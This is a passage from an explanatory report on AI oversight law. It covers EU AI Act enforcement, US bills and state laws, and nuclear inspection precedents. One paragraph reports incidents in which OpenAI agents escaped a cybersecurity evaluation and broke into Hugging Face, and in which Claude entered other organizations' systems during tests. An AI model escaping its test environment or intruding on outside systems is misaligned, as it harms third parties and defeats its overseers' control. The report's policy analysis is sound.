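The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if the danger is urgent and there is a prima facie infringement. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has an article on interim measures, but the AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, so the Commission would probably have to justify such a block under Article 93. A company could reply that rules of procedure cannot create a power. If the Commission won that argument, it would gain a fast way to block a model without asking the legislature for one.

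### What holds the Commission back

Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights that EU product law gives other manufacturers (SpringLex, *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*). Officials must state their exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an urgent case they can act first and hear the company afterwards, much as Hegseth did when he excluded Anthropic. Before being fined, a company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

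Under Article 78, officials may request only data they strictly need, must protect trade secrets, and must delete the data once they no longer need it.

The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists, which has 60 members according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or belongs under the stricter rules for systemic risk, it can send the AI Office a reasoned alert without waiting for harm to occur. But the Commission chooses the panel's members and does not have to act on an alert.

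A company has two months to ask the EU courts to annul a decision. The judges can change the amount of a fine, and may raise it. National governments, the European Parliament and the Council (where those governments vote on EU laws) can also sue without showing any injury of their own, which American legislators often cannot do. But the decision stays in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, and a full judgment often takes more than a year.

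Ordinary users have less influence. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that companies building products on someone else's model can complain about its developer. The complaints tool for the general public, however, does not cover model developers' duties.

### Changing the rules without a new law

The Commission can also change whom some of the rules cover through delegated acts, which are amendments it makes itself. The EU treaties confine these to "non-essential elements" of a law. The EU Court of Justice enforced that principle in 2012, when it annulled rules on patrolling sea borders. The rules involved political choices and affected fundamental rights, so the legislature had to make them.

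One delegated power lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission can add a use only within the eight areas already listed, and only if it is at least as risky as the uses already there. Because risk is hard to measure, this limit could weaken gradually. If each new use were 90 per cent as risky as the least risky use already listed, the fifth addition would be only 59 per cent as risky as the least risky use on the original list. Removing a use is harder, because the Commission must show both that the use no longer poses significant risk and that removing it will not reduce overall protection. Only a new law can change the list of banned practices.

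The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Suppose the Commission adopted a delegated act on 1 February 2027 to lower the threshold to 10<sup>24</sup>.

| Step | Who could stop it | Date in this example |
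|---|---|---|
| The Commission consults experts from every member state | Nobody has a veto | Before 1 February |
| It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council | Nobody yet | 1 February |
| Parliament and the Council consider it | 361 of Parliament's 720 members, or 20 of the 27 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population | By 1 May, or 1 August if either institution asks for more time |
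| The act takes effect | A court, if a government or a directly affected company sues | Within two months of publication |

Either institution alone can block the change. The US Supreme Court struck down this kind of legislative veto in *Chadha*, but the EU treaties expressly allow it. The veto is strongest before the act takes effect. Afterwards, Parliament could revoke the Commission's power to make further changes, but the new threshold would stay. Reversing that threshold would take another delegated act or a new law, and only the Commission can propose either.

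The Commission may not need to change the threshold, because it can place a single model under the stricter rules by an individual decision, based on criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users. Parliament does not get three months to object to such a decision. A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. If a developer quadrupled its training computation every year, for example, it would go from 10<sup>24</sup> operations to 10<sup>25</sup> in about 20 months, and the rules would then cover a new company without any action by officials. Keeping the rules' scope constant might require raising the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they get more capability from the same computation.

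### Delegated powers that renew themselves

The power to make these changes has an expiry date, but a weak one, because renewal is automatic unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, gives the Commission most of its delegated powers for five years from 1 August 2024. They then renew for further five-year periods unless either institution objects at least three months before the current period ends. The Commission must report on the powers nine months before the end of the five-year period.

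This is tacit renewal. Unlike a true sunset, it requires opponents of the power to win a vote to end it. The treaties require a majority of all 720 members of Parliament to revoke a delegated power, and presumably to oppose its extension too. If 600 members voted, and they split 340 to 260 against an extension, the power would continue because opponents would need 361 votes. The same vote would end the power under a sunset clause that required Parliament's approval for an extension, similar to the clauses in some American AI bills.

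A sunset clause also lets legislators bargain by withholding the votes needed to renew a power, as members of the US House did over section 702 in June 2026. Under a rule like Article 97, they would have needed a majority to end the power outright.

Parliament or the Council can revoke the delegation on any day, so the date gives them no extra legal power. It is useful mainly for the report, but the first report is poorly timed. It is due by about 1 November 2028, when the rules on most high-risk systems will have applied for eleven months and those on AI inside regulated products for only three. Objections are due by about 1 May 2029, a few weeks before the next European elections.

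Even if the Commission's power to change the threshold did expire, the Act would not shrink. The threshold would stay at 10<sup>25</sup>, and the Commission could no longer raise it or lower it. The powers to request information, test models, withdraw them and impose fines have no expiry date.

### The 2026 Omnibus

The EU changed the Act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it was meant to simplify the rules, and for many companies it did. It postponed the rules on most high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules on AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. It took effect six days before the first of these rules would have applied. It also softened a duty to train staff and simplified paperwork for small firms.

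One new delegated power can only loosen the rules. Under it, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices. It can also fine a company for every day of delay, up to 5 per cent of average daily income. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day. OpenAI sells a chatbot built on its own models, so the office can use these powers on it as well as the four that apply to models.

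The powers came with new safeguards. The office must share its preliminary findings, open its file on agreed terms and publish its decisions, and it may use what it collects only to enforce the Act. Where national law requires a judge to approve an inspection, the judge can check that the coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question the need for the inspection or demand the office's file. Only the EU courts can review the full legality of the decision to inspect, and they will usually rule after the inspectors have left.

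Higgs's ratchet fits this episode only partly. The law eased the burden on thousands of companies and tightened supervision of a few very large ones. This may be sensible, since the largest developers pose most of the systemic risk. From 2 December 2026, the law also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council approved this added ban in the ordinary way.

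### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. With so few people, the Commission could investigate only a few developers closely, however broad its authority.

The first requests for information went out that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set covered safety, outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

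It is unclear how binding these requests were. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, though it can be fined for answering falsely. But for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, so a developer would be unwise to ignore one. Unlike the American government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, a request under the Act must state a legal basis, which the company can contest.

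A harder dispute is whether the Act covers incidents during testing. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had entered other organizations' systems. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt the Act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official answered that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

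There is a good practical case for the official's view, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But the exemption depends on what the developer is doing, and "affects the market" is the kind of standard that let Congress regulate the feed Filburn grew for his chickens. If any outside effect brings an experiment under the Act, developers may find it hard to tell which experiments are still exempt.

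The Commission has continued its inquiries without settling the point. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed reports but officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its first requests. It had announced no infringement or fine by mid-October, and in November Virkkunen described a formal investigation as a possible next step.

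Critics disagree about whether this is too much or too little. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause because the rules were unclear and overlapping. The same month, Meta refused to sign the Commission-backed code of practice for general-purpose models, arguing that it went far beyond the Act. The Omnibus partly addresses Meta's objection by removing the Commission's power to make the code generally binding. But by Mätzler's account, the AI Office now expects developers either to sign the code or to meet its three chapters in another way, so the voluntary code could still become close to a rule in practice.

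Safety groups worry more that the Commission will hesitate to use its powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and campaigners urged it before August to use them "with confidence and resolve". Donald Trump had just threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" for fining Google €890 million under another law. The threat of American retaliation may restrain the Commission more than Article 94 does, and it would discourage even deserved fines.

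### The exemption for security and defence

These limits concern what the Commission may do to companies. The Act also restricts what governments may do with AI, but Article 2 excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whether a public agency or a private contractor runs the system.

Live face recognition shows the effect of the national security exemption. Police may scan a crowded street for a suspect only for a few listed purposes, and they normally need advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Act imposes neither condition on an intelligence service that runs the same cameras purely for national security. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, has objected that governments could therefore bring in banned forms of surveillance by calling them national security. The objection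 is strong because the exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of how dangerous the system is, and the government is usually the first to define that purpose.

Governments answer that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Act could not have gone much further. National constitutions and the European Court of Human Rights still restrict national security uses of AI, and in 2020 the EU Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. The Act also exempts only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore applies when police use an intelligence service's system to investigate ordinary crime, and the Commission still supervises a general-purpose model sold to the public even if an army is one of the customers.

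But courts can apply those other laws only after someone learns of the surveillance and brings a case, whereas the approval that police need comes beforehand. The two uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon, mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, would fall outside the Act if a European defence ministry or intelligence service bought a system solely for those purposes. The supplier's contract could then be the only limit written specifically for AI.

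## American designs for AI oversight: voluntary accords, expiring mandates and a right to compute

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's AI Act. In 2026 the Trump administration relied mainly on voluntary arrangements with AI companies, while members of Congress drafted bills that would give officials defined powers over the most capable models. New York and California wrote their own rules for developers. In 2025, Montana's legislature had instead given people a right to use computers, which the state may restrict only for strong reasons.

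The table compares an example of each approach. The federal example is the emergency orders in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill that Congress has not passed.

| | Executive arrangements | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act | New York's RAISE Act | Montana's Right to Compute Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models that companies submit for review, and safety promises by six companies | Development, release or internal use of a frontier model | The largest developers of frontier models | State and local restrictions on private computing |
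| Trigger | A company agrees to take part | Officials see an imminent catastrophic risk | A developer releases a model or has a serious incident | The government restricts someone's computing |
| Duration | No end date | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No end date | No end date |
| Reasons officials must give | None | A written basis, with new findings at each renewal | The attorney general must prove a breach in court | Proof that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored |
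| Route of appeal | None of its own | A hearing, then a federal court once the order is final | The state courts | The courts, once someone sues |

### Agreements without a statute

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and give a board committee oversight of the whole system. The Accord suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

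On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration had begun calling "Super Intelligence" five days earlier. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times reports that the force's charter gives it 120 days to advise the president on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. Its members will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report break-ins and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Counting from the announcement, their report is due around 1 February 2027.

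The Force can only make recommendations. But its members include Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, who excluded Anthropic from defence work, and Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is reportedly investigating OpenAI. So the officials whom new limits would restrain are helping to decide whether to recommend any.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in October that AI companies had taken on more and more duties while the government had accepted no matching limits. No published standard defines when a company has broken its commitments or which agency decides. Officials can keep a model off the market without publishing their reasons, so the company has little to appeal. Cato also reports Michael's view that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". A president could use the same discretion to punish a company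 whose chatbot he considered biased.

Cato overstates the lack of law. The June export order against Anthropic relied on a statute that still allows constitutional claims, and Anthropic won one of its two cases over the supply-chain designation. Cato's criticism applies better to the voluntary arrangements. A company that declines to take part has no order to challenge, and after Michael's remark it may not feel free to decline.

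There is still a reasonable case for flexibility. Six companies accepted the Accord in a day, whereas Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI in the three years since the Biden administration obtained similar promises. If a voluntary test measures the wrong thing, officials can replace it without amending a statute. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue, citing how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk management. But banks and brokers talk to those regulators under detailed statutes, and they can challenge a final order in court.

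Flexibility also exposes the companies to antitrust risk. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress could exempt such meetings from antitrust law, but the president can't do so by signing an accord.

### A draft that would expire

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a US House of Representatives discussion draft from June 2026, would give federal oversight a statutory basis by writing the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), into law. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

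The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI would license private organizations to check developers' safety work. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire one of these organizations. States could no longer pass laws aimed specifically at how companies develop models.

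Most of these provisions would end after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to a separate analysis by the Cato Institute. Cato considered this perhaps the draft's greatest weakness, because companies and officials would build a complex system that might then disappear. The private audits would begin a year after enactment and take place twice a year, so Congress would have about four rounds of results before it had to decide on renewal.

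This complaint is consistent with the organization's support for limits on government. The draft would replace improvised decisions, like the June export order, with procedures that companies know beforehand. If it lapsed, officials would keep their export powers and companies would lose the procedures. A sunset clause restrains a government only when it ends a power, because ending a rule that officials must follow gives them more freedom.

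The ban on state laws is a federal power over the states, so its expiry date favours them. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states still opposed the ban in a letter of 16 June. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes one of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, as objecting that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

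### Emergency orders with time limits

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The bill puts time limits on individual orders, but neither the bill itself nor its ban on certain state rules has an expiry date.

The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The catastrophe would have to be a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would also have to contribute to it in one of several listed ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control.

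Suppose the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. If the danger left no time to hear the company first, the secretary would have to explain that in writing. The company would have until 11 March to request a hearing. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and a decision would be due within 30 days of the request. The order would lapse by 15 April, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

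Keeping the restriction would require a written finding and a final order lasting up to 90 days. The secretary could renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days at a time, but every renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point.

These rules are stricter than those of the National Emergencies Act, which lets a president renew an emergency for a year by publishing a notice. But in both cases, the official who holds the power also decides whether to renew it, and only has to inform Congress. A secretary might repeat last quarter's reasons with a new date, though a court could stop that because it can review each renewal.

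Provisional orders are much harder to challenge. No court could review one until a final order followed, except on a claim that the emergency section or the secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. An order that the secretary withdrew within 45 days might therefore never reach a judge. The export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Under this bill, Anthropic would have received written reasons and Congress would have received a copy within three days, but the company would have been no better able to challenge the order in court. A company that believed officials were punishing its speech might not qualify for the exception, because it would be challenging one order rather than the section.

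The bill's most important limit would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other attempt. The limit responds to a problem seen with both health insurance and tariffs, where the government lost one power and used another to achieve much the same result. But the limit depends on the reason officials give. They could still use export law if they described a flaw as an ordinary security problem or objected to foreign access.

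The bill also lets the regulator raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which companies it covers. A new official could not use this power to bring in smaller companies, although more of them will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. The European Commission, by contrast, can move its threshold in either direction. The bill requires the regulator to review the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans every year and lets it add to them without a similar limit. The rules could therefore become steadily more demanding even as they cover fewer companies.

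### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the new Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a more intrusive system in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them. A company that released a model without doing so would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

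The same bill requires the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year. Officials would have to design the permanent system when they had barely begun testing, six years before the temporary one expired. Congress would not have to adopt the plan, but by the seventh year it would probably be choosing between versions of a permanent program and giving little thought to whether the program should end.

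Neither bill is likely to survive in its present form. Democrats won both chambers in November, and bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse when the old Congress ends. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte and other House Republicans hoped to pass their summer AI bill before then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrat Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

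Her version would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones. It would also require more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but would usually need four Republican senators to end debate in the Senate, and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto.

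### State laws and private verifiers

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill required developers to avoid "unreasonable risk" without defining it through examples, measurements or probabilities. The paper argued that the attorney general would therefore decide what the law meant, and legislators would have little further say.

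The objection had some merit, although American courts have applied standards of reasonable care for centuries, and the attorney general would still have had to persuade a judge. It also applies less to the final law. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the legislature dropped the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. From 1 January 2027, the law will mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, overseen by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Objections to a vague power led legislators to narrow it before it took effect.

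The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. Its private verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 10 per cent the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so a verifier could justify either answer.

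Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) strongly influenced the idea of licensed private verifiers. It proposed that government-licensed private bodies set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits, and the government could withdraw a verifier's licence if its standards were too weak. Several verifiers could compete and update their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

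California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed this model closely. The attorney general would license the verifiers, developers could choose whether to seek certification, and a certified developer would have a stronger defence if someone sued over harm its model caused. The bill did not pass that year, but Crowell & Moring reports that California enacted laws in autumn 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors.

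Private verifiers put some distance between officials and companies. Cato suggests that they could expose a government that invented a safety problem to block a disfavoured company's model. But a verifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient with them. Verifiers are also not fully independent of the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials license them and must revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods have become obsolete, so a verifier that resisted officials would risk its business.

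The verifiers' role has also grown between proposals, in little more than a year. In Ball's paper and SB 813, developers could choose certification in return for legal protection. The FRONTIER Act would make verification a federal requirement for the very largest developers, and would give immunity from most lawsuits to the verifiers but not to the developers. Different legislators wrote these proposals, and recent AI break-ins may justify the change.

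The administration has meanwhile tried to restrain state laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge such laws. The order also cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Colorado then replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, the White House called Fiefia's safety bill "unfixable", and it died in the state senate. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no power to override state laws. It may be right, but no court ruled on that argument in Colorado or Utah.

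### Montana's right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, restrains the government instead of developers. Any state or local restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply nearly the same test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict fundamental rights, and governments usually lose under it.

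If a county banned all data centres because one was noisy, the ban would probably fail under the Act. Preventing a nuisance from data centres counts as a compelling interest, but a noise limit would achieve that with much less interference. The Act also requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, so Montana has not ruled out regulating AI.

This test works fairly well against small steps, because the government must justify even a minor restriction. But its wording leaves gaps. It covers restrictions that infringe the rights to property and free expression, and if a challenger must prove such an infringement first, the Act may add little to what Montana's constitution already protects. The test also covers only computing for lawful purposes, and the legislature decides what is lawful. A duty to report on a model, or to let officials inspect it, might not count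 as a restriction on computing, so the state could gradually gain more information without having to pass the test.

No widely reported ruling has applied the Act, so nobody knows how judges will resolve these questions. The Act binds the state and its local governments, but not Congress, and a later legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state lawmakers, has adopted its own version, and legislators in Ohio have proposed a similar law. In New Hampshire, Representative Keith Ammon proposed putting the right in the state constitution, where a simple majority of legislators could not remove it.

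### Free speech as a limit on licensing

The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so it would protect AI developers more widely than Montana's Act if courts treated models or research as speech. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), by Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, concludes that lawmakers can restrict dangerous AI development, but that courts may strike down rules drafted without considering free speech and administrative law.

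Requiring a licence to release a model resembles a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens and is rarely allowed by courts. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software. An appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that this was an unlawful restraint on a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which set the panel's opinion aside, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the courts never settled the question.

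Model weights are harder to call speech than source code, because programmers read one another's code but nobody reads billions of weights to learn what someone thinks. Courts have also distinguished between what code expresses and what it does when someone runs it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that software for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the software did. Courts would probably treat a restriction on a model that can break into computers similarly, but they would apply a much stricter test to a restriction aimed at the political slant of a model's answers.

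If courts did treat the release of a model as fully protected speech, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be hard to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite, since it bars courts from hearing most challenges to a provisional order and leaves the company to sue over a final one. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the secretary to seek a judge's approval within a few days, which would also close the gap for short orders.

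Restrictions on research raise a stronger free-speech claim, because a scientific paper is plainly speech. The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge barred a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on a statute that treats some nuclear information as secret even if a private person worked it out. After about six months, the government dropped the case because other publications had printed similar material. No higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional. A government that wanted to classify a dangerous AI training method could cite the trial judge's order, but would need to act before the method spread.

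### Keeping options open

The Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, but build the capacity to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. One of its stated assumptions is that a technology so important to national security will eventually come under some government oversight. Another is that the necessary institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for dangerous systems to arrive will be unprepared.

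The export order of June 2026 supports them. The government had no power designed for AI but acted anyway, perhaps more clumsily than it would have with one.

Unlike financial options, government powers often have no expiry date. Bullock (2026) wants institutions to have tools for "foreseen or unforeseen future developments". The emergency economic powers of 1977, which President Trump used for tariffs, were tools of this kind. A power broad enough to meet unforeseen dangers can also be used in ways that lawmakers did not foresee. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, an interview with Bullock, also discusses the risk that government will misuse its powers over AI.

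Volokh's street cameras show another danger, since buying them made the next step cheaper. A government that has trained testers and built laboratories will likewise find it cheaper to require licences. Winter and Bullock intend this effect, because they want later regulation to be easier. The danger depends on whether officials need a new vote before they can use the capacity to restrict anyone.

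A rough calculation, with mostly invented figures, suggests that the disagreement depends much more on the risk of abuse than on the money. The June draft would spend $300 million on CAISI over three years. If this had a 5 per cent chance of preventing $50 billion of damage, the expected benefit would be $2.5 billion, or $2.2 billion after the cost. If an abuse did $20 billion of harm, the plan would be worthwhile as long as the chance of one was below 11 per cent.

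That chance is probably low for a centre that only tests models, and higher for an official who can take them off the market. The argument for keeping options open is therefore strong for expertise and much weaker for a permanent power to restrict models. Congress could fund the testing centre permanently and give any power to suspend models an expiry date, so that legislators would have to review how officials had used it.

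Wayne Crews and other free-market critics doubt that even this separation would hold. *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's critique of the administration's March 2026 legislative framework and a related Senate draft, warns that a light federal touch is "already positioned for expansion". The institute would rather bar the federal government from most AI regulation. That would prevent abuse of regulatory powers, but it would leave nobody in the federal government with the authority to stop a dangerous release, and officials would keep their export and procurement powers.

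The June draft nearly separated expertise from power. Under the sponsors' summary, CAISI would test models and license verifiers, and the summary lists no authority to withdraw a model from the market. But according to Cato, CAISI would also have to tell Congress about any gaps in its legal authority, and an agency that must regularly report such gaps will seldom say it has enough power.

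## Inspectors with bounded powers: nuclear and chemical treaties, and proposals for AI

International inspectors have much less room to expand their powers than domestic agencies do. The governments that write their mandates expect to be inspected themselves, so they settle in advance where inspectors may go, what they may see and how much notice they must give. Nuclear inspectors have worked under such limits for more than fifty years, and those limits led them to miss a secret weapons program in Iraq.

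### Nuclear inspection under the 1972 model

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to bombs. Each country signs its own agreement with the agency, following the model in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

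The model covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but it limits how inspectors can check that material. The state keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors compare them with what they count and measure. On routine visits they may go "only to the strategic points" agreed beforehand by the agency and the state. They may ask only for the minimum information they need, much like the European Commission under the AI Act. The state can require them to read sensitive designs on its premises, reject individual inspectors, and send officials to accompany the others. Most visits require between a day and a week of notice, although the agency may make some unannounced.

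The model also caps inspectors' time. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum is 30√*E* inspector-days, where *E* is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The cap never falls below 450 days. It is 600 days for a plant with 400 kilograms and 1,200 days for one with 1,600, so inspectors get half as much time per kilogram at the larger plant. The agency can raise the cap only if the state agrees.

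These limits helped make inspection acceptable. West Germany and Japan, for example, were building nuclear industries and did not want inspectors to pass their designs to foreign competitors. A government could therefore have reasons to refuse outsiders free access to its plants even if it had no interest in a bomb.

If routine visits are not enough, the agency can seek a special inspection of other places, but it must consult the state and get its agreement. If the state refuses, nobody can force entry, but the agency's board can declare the matter urgent and eventually report the state to the UN Security Council. The model also lets a state take material out of inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel, and the agency is not allowed to learn any secrets about that use.

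### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had accepted an agreement of this kind. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found an extensive secret weapons program that annual inspections of Iraq's declared sites had almost entirely missed (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors visited regularly, in buildings that were not on their route.

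The 1972 model required the agency to ensure that safeguards covered all material, including secret material. But inspectors who see only declared material at agreed points can confirm that a country's accounts are accurate without learning what the accounts leave out.

The agency could fix some of this under its existing authority, but other measures needed new legal authority, according to an IAEA booklet. That came with the Model Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Under the protocol, a state must also report on nuclear research, uranium mines, waste, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can take environmental samples at places the state never declared, for example to check dust for traces of enriched uranium.

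The agency must normally give 24 hours' notice before visiting a location outside the declared sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) explains that two hours can be enough for another building on a site where inspectors are already working, which would have helped at Tuwaitha. The protocol still requires a reason for each visit, such as an inconsistency in the state's reports, and it forbids the agency to check every declaration routinely.

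To get these powers, the agency had to offer a new text rather than read "strategic points" more broadly, as American judges did with "commerce". The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains that the new powers take effect in each country only when that country brings its protocol into force. By March 2023, 141 states had done so, according to an IAEA factsheet. Requiring each country's consent is a strong protection against gradual growth, but a government with a secret program has the best reason to decline, and the agency cannot make it accept.

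### When a state stops cooperating

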